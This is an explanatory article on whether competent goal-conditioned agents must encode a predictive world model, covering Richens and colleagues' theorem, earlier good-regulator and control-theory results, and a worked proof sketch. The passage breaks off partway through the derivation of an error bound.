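# Must general goal-directed agents contain a predictive model of their environment?

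## What would it mean for an agent to contain a model of its environment?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal. Warehouse robots, chess programs and language models that book flights are all agents. Engineers give some agents a model of the environment, a component that predicts what each action would lead to, and the agent uses those predictions to plan. They train other agents to choose actions directly from the situation, without such a component. Researchers have long disagreed about whether an agent can become competent at a broad range of tasks without learning a model in some form.

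Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, formalized the dispute and proved a theorem that bears on it. If an agent does well enough on a wide class of goals, including goals that take many steps in a set order, then the probability that each action leads to each outcome in each situation can be calculated from the agent's choices, within some margin of error. The margin shrinks as the agent gets better at its goals, or as the goals it can handle get longer. The theorem holds whatever the agent's design and however it learned. How much it establishes depends on the technical definitions of "agent", "well enough", "model" and "contain".

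### States, actions and transition probabilities

The environment is a controlled Markov process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state s and action a, a transition probability P(s'|s,a), the chance that the next state will be s'. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, the same process with a reward added is called a Markov decision process.

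*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a small example. Five positions lie in a row, and the agent can try to move left or right. A move to the right succeeds with probability p_R and a move to the left with probability p_L; a failed move leaves the agent where it was. At either end, the outward move leads back to the middle position. Four moves to the right take the agent from the leftmost position to the rightmost with probability p_R⁴. Anyone who knows the layout, p_L and p_R can work out everything else about this environment.

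Richens and colleagues make the usual assumptions about such processes. The process has finitely many states and at least two, but finitely many, actions, since an agent with one action has nothing to choose. The probabilities stay the same over time (the process is "stationary"). For any two states, some sequence of actions has a non-zero chance of leading from the first to the second. The agent also sees the true state at each step and chooses its actions without randomness.

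Reachability means that nothing the agent does is irreversible. In a finite environment of this kind, an agent that keeps trying can eventually get from any state to any other with probability 1, which Richens and colleagues prove as the first lemma of their argument. The theorem therefore does not cover a robot that can fall down a stairwell and stay there. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states the condition more strictly, requiring a finite sequence of actions that reaches the target with certainty. The row of five positions does not meet this stricter condition if a move can fail, but the original proof does not require it.

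### Goals, depth and the failure rate

A policy is the rule that maps what has happened so far to the agent's next action. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal as input, so one agent can receive many instructions.

Richens and colleagues write these goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The simplest goal consists of a set of acceptable state-action pairs and an operator that specifies when one of them must occur. Now means the current step, Next means the following step, and Eventually means some future step, with no deadline. Simple goals can form a sequence that the agent must complete in order. A composite goal consists of one or more such sequences, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. Its goal depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

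The paper's example is a maintenance robot with a faulty machine. The robot can repair the machine through a fixed series of N actions, each of which must produce the right result before the next. Or it can find an engineer and raise the alarm, which is a single Eventually goal. Either course satisfies the composite goal, which has depth N because the repair has N sub-goals and the alert has one.

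An agent gets only one try at a Next goal in a sequence. Suppose the sequence is "Eventually reach the workbench, then Next have the panel open". A robot that reaches the bench, fails to open the panel, leaves and comes back to open it has failed, even though the panel is now open. Richens and colleagues chose their definition to rule out such retries, which their proof requires because it uses the number of successes in a fixed number of attempts. The agent therefore has to track its progress through the sequence, so its policy takes the whole history as input, not only the current state.

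Real agents are rarely optimal, so the theorem asks for less. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ (delta) up to depth n if, for every composite goal of depth n or less,

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it).

An agent with δ = 0 is optimal, and every agent meets the condition at δ = 1. The condition compares the agent with the best that any policy could do in that environment, so a highly competent agent can still fail most of the time. Suppose the machine is so badly damaged, and engineers so scarce, that the best possible robot succeeds 2% of the time. A robot with δ = 0.1 then has to succeed only 1.8% of the time.

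A robot can also execute well but choose badly. Suppose that starting either the repair or the search for an engineer rules out the other, and that the repair would work with probability 0.3 and the search with probability 0.6. A robot that chooses the repair and carries it out flawlessly has half the best achievable probability of success, so its failure rate is at least 0.5. The proof uses choices like this, between two courses with different odds, to measure the environment.

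The condition concerns only the agent's competence. Richens and colleagues do not assume that the agent has coherent preferences or beliefs, as the classical axioms of rational choice do. But the condition applies to each goal separately, so an agent that does well on most goals but fails badly on one does not meet it. Lu and colleagues consider this unrealistic for any agent in a large environment, where skill is bound to be uneven. The agents that Richens and colleagues trained for their own experiments did not meet the condition.

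### What people call a world model

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes its use for predictors of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Three senses matter for the theorem.

Richens and colleagues use "model" to mean a one-step predictor, which is a set of estimates of the transition probabilities, each within a known distance ε of the true value. One step is enough because, in a Markov process, longer predictions can be made by chaining one-step predictions. Errors build up along the chain. If p_R is 0.8, four moves to the right in a row succeed with probability 0.41, but an estimate of 0.75 gives 0.32.

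Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often use the term "world model" for a representation of the current state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines it roughly as a representation of some feature of the world that a simple function can read off the network's internal activity. The paper gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network represents the robot's place on a floor plan. In an actual case, researchers could read the state of an Othello board from the activity of a network that had learned from sequences of moves in the game. The definition deliberately leaves out the effects of actions, so the vacuum cleaner's network could meet it without representing whether the wheels will slip on the rug.

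Engineers also use the term for an explicit simulator, a separate module that the agent uses to plan. The agent simulates candidate actions, compares the predicted results and picks the best action. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes an early design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The designers of such a system know where the model is because they built it as a separate module.

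The theorem concerns the one-step predictor. It doesn't guarantee that a competent agent has an identifiable module for prediction, or that the agent runs simulations before it acts.

### Model-based and model-free agents

Reinforcement learning has two broad styles of training. Model-based methods learn a predictor of the environment, or are given one, and use it to plan or to improve the policy. Model-free methods adjust either the policy itself or a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. They never fit an explicit predictor of what happens next.

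An agent with a good model of its environment needs fewer interactions to learn and can carry its knowledge over to new tasks, and its overseers can check its plans against the model. But real environments are hard to predict, and an agent that plans with a faulty model is limited by the model's errors. If an agent could be broadly competent without a model, developers could skip the hardest part of building it.

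The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit internal model, and later systems seemed to support him. *General agents need world models*, a conference poster (Richens, Abel and colleagues), lists the robot-control systems PaLM-E, RT-2 and π0 as highly competent and model-free. According to Zhu, RT-2 learned its actions directly from demonstrations, and its developers did not explicitly model the environment's dynamics. However, Li and colleagues mention a report of navigation agents that learned without a model and developed what look like internal maps. This evidence is suggestive, but a map represents state, so it does not show whether the agents had also learned what their actions do.

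The theorem allows for model-free training, but it implies that an agent trained this way must still learn the environment's dynamics if it succeeds broadly enough. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Goldie and Richens, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by another route. It shows that agents with value functions, when trained on a rich enough set of rewards, implicitly encode a unique and accurate world model. Its method for extracting that model uses the agent's value estimates and rewards as well as its policy, whereas the 2025 theorem uses only the policy.

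### What "contains" means

In the theorem's sense, an agent contains a world model if one can calculate the transition probabilities, within the stated error, from its policy alone. One gives the agent a series of goals, records which action it picks for each, and calculates the probabilities from those choices. This does not require inspecting the agent's internal workings or letting it act and watching the results. Richens and colleagues give a single procedure that works for every agent and environment that meet their assumptions.

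An agent's choice can carry this kind of information, as the row of five positions shows. Suppose the agent starts in the middle with the goal "Eventually reach either end, then Next be in the middle". Its probability of success is at best p_L if it heads for the left end and p_R if it heads for the right. So if an optimal agent goes left, p_L is at least as large as p_R. If the agent is known only to have a failure rate of at most 0.1, the same choice shows only that p_L is at least nine tenths of p_R. Richens and colleagues construct a series of goals on this principle, and the agent's choices give increasingly close estimates of the probability itself.

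Inferring facts about an environment from an agent's behavior depends on knowing that the agent is competent. A post on the forum LessWrong about how much information an optimal policy contains about its environment gives the example of a mouse that chews through yellow boxes and ignores blue ones. Someone who knows that the mouse always finds the cheese can infer that the cheese is in the yellow boxes, while someone who doesn't know the mouse's record learns only that it likes yellow boxes.

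How much an agent's policy reveals about its environment also depends on how many goals the agent accepts. The LessWrong post reports a calculation for agents that maximise a single reward over states, assuming complete initial ignorance about the environment. An optimal policy carries exactly enough information to specify one action for each state, which is five bits for five states and two actions. A transition probability is a real number, and no finite number of bits can specify it exactly. The policy of an agent with one goal therefore reveals rather little about its environment. If an agent accepts many goals, its choices under different goals can provide different information about the same transition.

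This is a weak sense of "contain". An enormous lookup table with a good response for every goal and every history would count as containing a model. Li and colleagues, discussing a table for tic-tac-toe, find it unhelpful to call such a table a model of the game. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They claim that the policy encodes the model, not that the agent plans with it or knows it in any deeper sense.

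### Planning and inverse reinforcement learning

Given two of the three, it can be possible to work out an agent's environment, goal or policy. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems, each of which has a different one of the three as the unknown.

| Problem | What one starts with | What one works out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | World model and goal | Policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | World model and policy | Goal |
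| Richens and colleagues' theorem | Policy and goals | World model |

Planning uses a map and a destination to find a route. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the map and the route to infer the traveller's intended destination. Behaviour in one environment usually fits several possible rewards, so determining the reward fully requires knowing what the agent would do in multiple environments. The new direction is to infer the environment from the agent's behaviour and goals, and determining the environment fully requires knowing what the agent would do for multiple goals.

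Earlier work also inferred an agent's model from its behaviour. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) uses an agent's observations and actions in a foraging task to fit both the reward it seeks and the model it acts on. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) does the same for tasks with continuous states and actions. Both methods recover the dynamics that the agent assumes, which may be wrong. The theorem recovers the dynamics of the actual environment, because it measures the agent's competence by success in that environment. Richens and colleagues note that the same procedure returns the agent's own model if one instead assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to that model. This assumption presupposes that the agent has a model, so the procedure no longer proves that it has one.

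## What had earlier theorems shown about controllers and models?

The idea that a competent controller must model the system it controls is much older than goal-conditioned agents. Researchers in cybernetics, control theory, decision theory and causal inference each proved something like it, but each proof used "model" in a different sense, and one used a very weak sense.

### The good regulator theorem

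Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, asked whether the designer of a complex regulator must build a model of the system or whether doing so is optional. Their examples included airport traffic control and the brain, which they regarded as a regulator for its owner's survival. In their set-up, the system's state S has a fixed probability distribution. The regulator responds with an action R, which may be partly random, and S and R together determine an outcome Z.

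Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible. Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs, and it rises as the outcomes spread out more evenly. They preferred it to numerical measures of error because it also applies to outcomes that people can only sort into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawl. Entropy doesn't measure whether an outcome is good, so a regulator that always lets a reservoir run dry counts as successful under this definition.

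To prove the theorem, suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. Suppose also that z₁ occurs 60% of the time overall and z₂ 40%, so the entropy of the outcomes is 0.97 bits. If the regulator took the first action more often in that state, so that the split became 70% to 30%, the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits, which means the regulator was not optimal. So all the actions an optimal regulator might take in a given state must lead to the same outcome, and it could always take the same one without changing the outcome. The simplest optimal regulator therefore follows a fixed rule R = h(S), where h maps the system's states to the regulator's actions.

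Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system, and concluded that model-making, previously optional for designers, was now compulsory. They acknowledged that some optimal regulators do not follow such a rule, but described those as unnecessarily complex.

A function can be constant, which creates a problem. Suppose a river that is either low or high feeds a tank through a valve.

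| | River low | River high |
|---|---|---|
| Valve shut | Tank stays half full | Tank stays half full |
| Valve open | Tank drains | Tank overflows |

A regulator that always keeps the valve shut is optimal, because it gets the same outcome every time, and it is about as simple as a regulator can be. Its rule, h(low) = h(high) = shut, is a function of the river's state, so the regulator counts as a model of the river. But nobody could learn from its actions whether the river is low or high, or what opening the valve would do.

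*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), a LessWrong post, reports that the 1970 paper has more than 1,700 citations and that people still dispute whether it proves what its title claims. The paper does not prove that claim if "model" has its ordinary meaning.

### Wentworth's repair

John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, also objected that the proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so a regulator that merely copied the state to its output would count as a model of the system, however complex the system was. He therefore gave the regulator an observation X in place of the state. He also changed the regulator's goal from minimizing entropy to maximizing expected utility.

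The best action then depends only on the posterior, which is the probability of each state given X. Two observations with the same posterior present the same choice, so the simplest optimal regulator treats them alike. It acts as if it had computed the posterior and then discarded X. Wentworth was unsure whether this would also hold for entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) also covers regulators with imperfect knowledge of the state. But a regulator can act as if it had a posterior without having one, since a table that lists an action for each observation could produce the same behavior.

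Wentworth's main result gives conditions under which the regulator must store the posterior. In this setting, the regulator first receives X and keeps only a summary M. It then receives Y, which determines the decision problem it faces, and acts on M and Y. The summary must be as small as possible without making any decision worse.

Suppose a gambler studies a weather chart in the morning and may carry one short note into the afternoon, when someone will offer a bet that pays £1 if it rains. If the bet always costs 50p, the note need only record whether rain is more likely than not, so it can be the same whether the gambler puts the chance of rain at 0.6 or 0.7. If the bet might cost 65p, the gambler should accept if the chance is 0.7 and refuse if it is 0.6, so the notes must differ. If the bet might cost any amount, there is a price between any two probabilities, so the note must record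 the exact chance of rain, which leaves no room for anything else.

The general condition is that for any two different posteriors, some value of Y makes different actions optimal. M must then differ whenever the posteriors differ, and because it is as small as possible, it carries no other information, so it is an encoding of the posterior. The condition excludes the valve that is always shut, because a single task with a single best action requires no memory.

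The result holds only if the regulator is exactly optimal and its storage is so limited that it keeps nothing it doesn't need. Wentworth gives no error bound for a regulator that is only nearly optimal. The regulator also only has to store beliefs about the system's state, which are closer to the robot vacuum's floor plan than to a prediction of what each action would do.

### Models that an observer attributes

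Research on artificial life has produced many simple agents that perform their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, accommodate these agents by changing what it means to have a model. In their setup, both the agent and its environment are deterministic. The agent's internal state determines its action, and its sensor readings change that state. The agent counts as a good regulator if, from some starting point, the agent and environment together never leave a set of acceptable conditions.

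Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C. An observer who knows how the thermostat and the room behave can find a set of pairs, each made up of a thermostat state and a room state, that the system never leaves once it is in it. The observer can then interpret each thermostat state, such as "heating on", as the belief that the room is in one of the states paired with it. Virgo and colleagues prove that such beliefs always update consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every room state that the old belief and the reading leave possible. The new belief also always implies that the temperature is acceptable. An agent is a good regulator of its environment if and only if an observer can interpret it in this way. The agent need not observe the whole environment.

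The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so the observer attributes to it a single unchanging belief that the door is in one of the acceptable positions. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call the model trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, and expect many agents of interest to lie somewhere in between. They offer no way to separate the trivial part of a model from the rest. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that every design should start with a model.

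Their theorem also gives no way to learn about an unfamiliar environment by studying an agent, because the observer has to supply the environment's dynamics to find the set of combinations. If the same agent can regulate three different environments, an observer may attribute to it a model of any of the three.

### The internal model principle

In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a much more specific result, the internal model principle. It covers linear systems, in which the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each. An outside process, also linear, generates disturbances and moving targets. The designer knows what kind of signal this process produces, such as a constant push or a hum of a certain frequency, but not how strong it will be. The controller has to bring the error, the difference between the system's output and its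 target, to zero, and has to keep doing so if the system's properties change slightly. Francis and Wonham proved that any such controller must respond to the error and must contain, within its feedback loop, a copy of the outside process.

A heated room with a draught shows why. Let e be the difference between the room's temperature and its target, and u the heat that the controller adds, in degrees per step. Suppose that half of any difference persists to the next step and that the draught removes 2 degrees each time:

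e(next) = 0.5e + u − 2

A controller that responds only to the current error e, with u = −0.5e, leaves the room permanently 2 degrees too cold. Suppose it also keeps a running total z of past errors and sets u = −0.5e − 0.25z. The total stops changing only when the error is zero. It settles at −8, where the heater supplies exactly the 2 degrees that the draught removes. If the draught strengthened to 3 degrees, the total would settle at −12, and nobody would need to measure the draught.

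The running total is the internal model. A constant draught follows the rule "the next value equals the present one", and so does the total whenever the error is zero. To cancel an oscillating disturbance, a controller needs a component that oscillates at the same frequency. A designer could replace the running total with a heater set to add exactly 2 degrees, but the error would return as soon as the heater weakened a little, which is why the principle requires the controller to tolerate small changes.

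Here the model is an identifiable part of the controller, but it represents the draught, not the room. Many other settings of the two multipliers would also work, so one cannot infer from the controller's design how quickly the room loses heat. The task is also always to hold one error at zero. According to Virgo and colleagues, attempts to generalise such results often need strong assumptions. For example, a recent version of the principle requires the controller to fully observe the system it controls.

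### Savage's representation theorem

The statistician Leonard Savage started from the consistency of an agent's preferences instead of its success. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he considered an agent that ranks every possible act, where an act is a list of what the agent would get in each possible state of the world. His axioms require the ranking to be complete and free of cycles. They also require that when two acts give the same result in some states, those states don't affect which of the two the agent prefers. He adds a few technical conditions.

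If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, Savage proved, there is a single probability distribution P over the states and a utility function u, unique apart from its zero point and unit, such that

the agent prefers act f to act g exactly when E_P[u(f)] > E_P[u(g)],

where E_P is the average weighted by P. The agent need not calculate any of this. Its preferences merely have to fit the formula.

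An agent's choices between bets reveal its probabilities. Suppose it would rather win £100 if it rains tomorrow than win £100 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red, when 30 of the balls are red. If it prefers the bet on the urn when 40 are red, its probability for rain lies between 0.3 and 0.4. Urns with other numbers of red balls would narrow the range. The method assumes that the agent values £100 equally in wet and dry weather. Otherwise, a preference for the bet on rain might only mean that it needs the money more when it rains.

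But these are the agent's own probabilities. In a desert where it rains one day in a thousand, an agent that gives rain a probability of 0.35 every day can satisfy all of Savage's axioms while repeatedly losing money on bets. The theorem therefore establishes that the agent has a full set of beliefs, but those beliefs may all be wrong. It also assumes a degree of consistency that, as Richens and colleagues note, current AI agents do not have.

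### Agents that adapt to a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, required the agent to succeed in many altered versions of the environment. They describe an environment by a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a set of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision. Its utility depends on the decision and on some of the variables.

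The theorem assumes that the decision does not affect any variable that the utility depends on. A weather forecast meets this condition, since it doesn't change the weather. The theorem also assumes that the best policy depends on the probabilities of the variables' values. This excludes tasks like the tank, where the same action is best whatever the river does.

The changes to the environment are "local interventions". Each one alters a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as fixing the value, shifting it by a set amount or swapping true for false. The agent must also cope with mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q, and with the loss of some of its observations. The agent knows which change has been made and must respond without retraining. The theorem also covers agents that cope without this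 information, since they could be given it and ignore it. After every change, the agent's expected utility may fall short of the best possible by at most its regret, δ, which is an amount of utility, whereas the failure rate in the 2025 theorem is a fraction.

The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an inspector must ship or scrap a part without seeing it, and scores 1 for shipping a sound part or scrapping a faulty one and 0 otherwise. The factory coats the part with probability q and otherwise breaks it. The inspector knows q but not which happened. Let p be the unknown probability that a coated part is sound. Shipping then has an expected score of qp and scrapping has one of 1 − qp, so an optimal inspector switches to shipping once q exceeds 1/(2p). If the switch comes at q = 0.625, p must be 0.8. If the factory instead leaves the part uncoated with probability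 q and otherwise breaks it, a switch at q = 0.833 means that an uncoated part is sound with probability 0.6. The inspector's decisions alone therefore show that coating makes a part more likely to be sound.

An inspector with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so the estimate of p could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84. Halving the maximum regret to 0.025 roughly halves the possible error, which narrows the range to between 0.78 and 0.82.

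Richens and Everitt prove that this works in general. An optimal agent's decisions determine the whole network of variables that influence its utility, including those it never observes. If the agent's regret is at most δ, the error in each recovered probability is at most γ(δ), which is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. The recovered network contains no false causal links, but it may lack some weak ones. For example, if the coating raised the chance of a sound part only from 0.78 to 0.80, a regret of 0.05 could hide the effect.

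The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. It can fail if, for example, one variable affects the spread of another but not its average, because the best decision may then never change. Such exceptions require finely tuned parameters, and the chance of drawing them at random is zero. Richens and Everitt also tested the procedure on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, and found that it could recover the causal structure.

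Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. The regret grows in proportion to the model's error. They describe their theorem as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem, which seems fair, since theirs concerns the true environment and allows for imperfect agents. But it makes the very demanding assumption that the agent can cope with every local intervention on every variable. Recovering the model also requires knowing the variables and the agent's utility. They expect that agents that handle fewer interventions would still reveal part of the network.

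Their theorem does not cover agents whose actions change the environment they later act in, which excludes nearly every robot. They thought the proof could be extended to such agents. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that, according to its title, establishes the result "even under mediation", meaning when decisions affect the environment.

The 2024 theorem also keeps the agent's objective fixed while the environment changes. People usually do the reverse with a general-purpose agent, giving it one goal after another in much the same environment. Richens and Everitt showed that optimal policies for all the altered environments determine the optimal policies for every other objective, but they did not show the converse. Wentworth had varied the objective, but only for a perfect regulator, and he recovered beliefs about the state. In 2025, Richens and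 colleagues were the first to prove that competence at many goals in a single, unaltered environment determines the probabilities of each action's outcomes there, with an error that can be calculated from how often the agent falls short.

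## How can an agent's choices reveal the probabilities of its environment?

In the proof by Richens and colleagues, an observer infers one transition probability at a time. The method is much like the bets on rain, in which an observer changes the number of red balls in the urn until the agent changes its preference, but it uses goals instead of bets. Each goal has two branches, and the chance of completing either branch depends on the unknown probability p and on a threshold k that the observer sets. As k rises, one branch gets easier and the other gets harder. A competent agent switches branches at a value of k that depends on p, so the observer can work out p from that value.

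In the row of five positions, for example, suppose an observer wants to know the chance that a move to the right from the middle position succeeds, and that this chance is 0.3. Then s is the middle position, a is "move right", s' is the position one step to the right, and p = P(s'|s,a) = 0.3. The proof also needs a second action, b, which here is "move left". The agent starts at the left end of the row.

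### The either-or goal

The agent makes an attempt whenever it takes action a in state s. The attempt succeeds if the next state is s' and fails otherwise. Each attempt uses two sub-goals. The first is "Eventually be in s and take a". The second is "Next be in s'" if the goal requires a success, or "Next be anywhere except s'" if it requires a failure. A string of m attempts, with a required result for each, is a sequence of 2m sub-goals. Richens and colleagues add one more sub-goal at the front to fix the agent's first action, so the whole goal has depth n = 2m + 1.

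In words, the either-or goal for a threshold k is:

- take action a first, and then succeed at most k times in m attempts; or
- take action b first, and then succeed more than k times in m attempts.

The formal language has no phrase for "at most k times", so the goal has to list every acceptable order of successes and failures. With m = 2 and k = 1, the list has four entries:

- a first, then a success and a failure;
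- a first, then a failure and a success;
- a first, then two failures;
- b first, then two successes.

Every possible string of results appears exactly once, and k determines only whether the string begins with a or b. A goal with m attempts therefore has 2^m sequences, or 1,024 for ten attempts.

The opening action commits the agent, because an agent that starts with a can't later complete a sequence that starts with b. This is the action's only purpose, so any two different actions would work as the signal. It may move the agent somewhere inconvenient, but the agent can always get back. If the agent happens to start in s, an opening a counts as the first attempt, but this makes no difference because that attempt also succeeds with probability p.

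Because of the rule against retries, the agent can't discard an unlucky attempt.

With a single attempt (m = 1, k = 0), the agent chooses between one failure and one success, and its choice shows only whether p is above or below one half. With ten attempts, the observer can compare the branches at ten thresholds, from k = 0 to k = 9.

### The best possible chance in each branch

The next step is to show that the best chance of completing each branch depends only on p, m and k. Let X be the number of successes in m independent trials that each succeed with probability p. Then

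P(X = r) = [m! / (r!(m − r)!)] × p^r × (1 − p)^(m − r),

which is the binomial distribution. Richens and colleagues prove that no agent can complete the a-branch with a probability above P(X ≤ k), or the b-branch with a probability above P(X > k), and that some policy achieves each of these.

Between attempts, the agent can choose its route back to s, wait as long as it likes or take other actions in s first. None of this changes the probability that the next attempt succeeds, because the environment is Markov. If the agent stops before making all m attempts, it will certainly fail.

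To make this rigorous, Richens and colleagues add an imaginary action that returns the agent directly to s from any state. An extra action can't lower the best achievable probability of meeting the goal, because the agent can always ignore it. The agent's best policy is then to take the required opening action, then take a whenever it is in s and the imaginary action whenever it is anywhere else. Each required success contributes a factor of p and each required failure a factor of 1 − p, so a string with r successes has probability p^r(1 − p)^(m − r). No history can match two different strings, so their probabilities add. With p = 0.3 and m = 10, for example, there are 120 strings with exactly three successes. Each has probability 0.00222, so their total probability is 0.267, which is P(X = 3).

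This gives an upper limit for the real environment, where the imaginary action doesn't exist. To show that a real policy can reach the limit, we need a reliable way back to s. We first list the states from which a single action has some chance of leading to s, then add the states from which a single action has some chance of leading to one of those, and so on. The list eventually includes every state, because the agent can reach s from any state by some sequence of actions. In each state, the policy takes the action that has some chance of bringing the agent one stage closer to s. If the agent lands somewhere else, it follows the action for its new state.

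From any state, this policy has some chance of reaching s within a fixed number of steps. Because there are finitely many states, that chance is always at least some positive minimum, so the probability that the agent has not yet reached s shrinks towards zero as it takes more steps. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so the delay doesn't affect whether the agent succeeds. In the row of five positions, the agent is still in the middle after a failed attempt, and after a successful one it keeps trying to move left until it gets back to the middle.

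The agent returns to s with probability 1, so the "Eventually" sub-goals don't reduce its chance of success. The opening action doesn't reduce it either, because the agent can just take that action. Success therefore depends only on the results of the attempts, as it did with the imaginary action, so the real policy reaches the upper limit.

Cifuentes notes that these goals depend on the environment only through the one transition probability. This holds only if the agent can return to s. Otherwise, its choice between the branches would also reflect the risk of getting stuck before making all m attempts.

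### Where an optimal agent switches

When k is low, the a-branch allows very few successes and the b-branch is easier. Each increase in k moves some strings from the b-branch to the a-branch, until the a-branch includes them all. An optimal agent therefore starts with b when k is low and with a when k is high. Its switching point, k*, is the lowest k at which it starts with a.

For p = 0.3 and m = 10, the best chances are:

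| k | Start with a: at most k successes | Start with b: more than k successes | Optimal first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | b |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | b |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | b |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | a |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | a |

The a-branch is even easier at every higher k. The optimal agent therefore switches at k* = 3, the smallest k for which the probability of at most k successes exceeds one half. This makes k* the median of X. The median of a binomial distribution is within 1 of its mean, mp, so k*/m is within 1/m of p.

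Richens and colleagues' overview of the proof gives the median as p(m + 1) rounded down, but that is the formula for the most likely number of successes. The two are often equal, as they are here, but with p = 0.1 and m = 8 the most likely number is 0 and the median is 1. The full proof doesn't rely on the formula.

The published algorithm estimates p as (k* − 1/2)/m. Here that gives 2.5/10 = 0.25, which is 0.05 too low, while k*/m would be exactly right. An optimal agent switches at k = 3 when p is between about 0.26 and 0.36, and if p were 0.25 it would switch at k = 2, so the estimate falls just outside the range that could have produced the observed switch. Subtracting one half makes the estimate slightly too low when m is small, but the difference between the two formulas is 1/(2m), which shrinks to zero as m grows. The reason for the one half appears in the second error bound below.

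### What an imperfect agent's choice shows

Suppose the agent has a failure rate of at most δ, with δ less than 1. Its policy is deterministic, so it always takes the same first action for a given goal. That action must be a or b, since any other action makes success impossible, and the best possible agent always has some chance of success.

If the agent starts with a, its chance of achieving the goal is at most P(X ≤ k). It may well be lower, because the agent might blunder later. The best possible agent would take the easier branch, and its chance is the larger of P(X ≤ k) and P(X > k). The competence condition requires the agent to have at least 1 − δ times that chance. Therefore:

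- if the agent starts with a, then P(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(X > k);
- if the agent starts with b, then P(X > k) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(X ≤ k).

The observer doesn't need to know how the agent would continue after its first action, because the inequalities use only the limit on the agent's chance of success. If the agent executes a branch badly, its chance is below that limit.

Since P(X > k) = 1 − P(X ≤ k), the two inequalities imply that P(X ≤ k) is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) if the agent starts with a, and that P(X > k) is at least this fraction if it starts with b. The fraction is 1/2 for an optimal agent (δ = 0), 1/3 for δ = 0.5 and 1/11 for δ = 0.9.

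With δ = 0.5, an agent in the example must have at least half the best possible chance of success. At k = 2 the best chance is 0.617, so the agent needs at least 0.309, and the a-branch gives up to 0.383. At k = 3 it needs 0.325, and the b-branch gives up to 0.350. The agent can therefore start with either action at k = 2 and k = 3. At k = 1 it needs 0.425 and the a-branch gives at most 0.149, so it must start with b. At k = 4 the requirement is the same and the b-branch gives at most 0.150, so it must start with a. The switching point can be 2, 3 or 4, and the published formula gives estimates of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35 respectively.

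An agent that takes the harder branch has less room for mistakes afterwards. If it starts with a at k = 2, its chance of success is at most 0.383 and must be at least 0.309, so later mistakes can reduce that maximum by only about a fifth.

Smaller failure rates may not change the switching point. In this example, starting with a at k = 2 requires a δ of at least 0.38, and starting with b at k = 3 requires at least 0.46. An agent with a failure rate of 0.3 must therefore switch at the same point as an optimal agent. This happens because k* has only eleven possible values, and the two branches differ enough at each threshold that a moderately competent agent can't choose the worse one without exceeding its failure rate.

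### From the switching point to an error bound

At the switching point the agent starts with a, and at the threshold just below it the agent starts with b. The two choices together give

P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ),

because having more than k* − 1 successes is the same as having at least k*. With δ = 0, these two conditions define a median. With a larger δ, they allow k* to lie further out in either tail of the distribution, but not so far that the tail beyond it has a probability below (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

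The remaining task is to turn this into a distance from the mean. Richens and colleagues use the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which limits how often any random quantity can exceed its mean by a given amount. If X has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then for any positive t

P(X ≥ μ + tσ) ≤ 1/(1 + t²).

Here μ = mp and σ = √(mp(1 − p)). Suppose first that k* is above the mean, and let t = (k* − mp)/σ, which is the number of standard deviations between them. Then

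(1 − δ)/(2 − δ) ≤ P(X ≥ k*) ≤ 1/(1 + t²).

Taking the reciprocal of both ends gives

1 + t² ≤ (2 − δ)/(1 − δ) = 1 + 1/(1 − δ).

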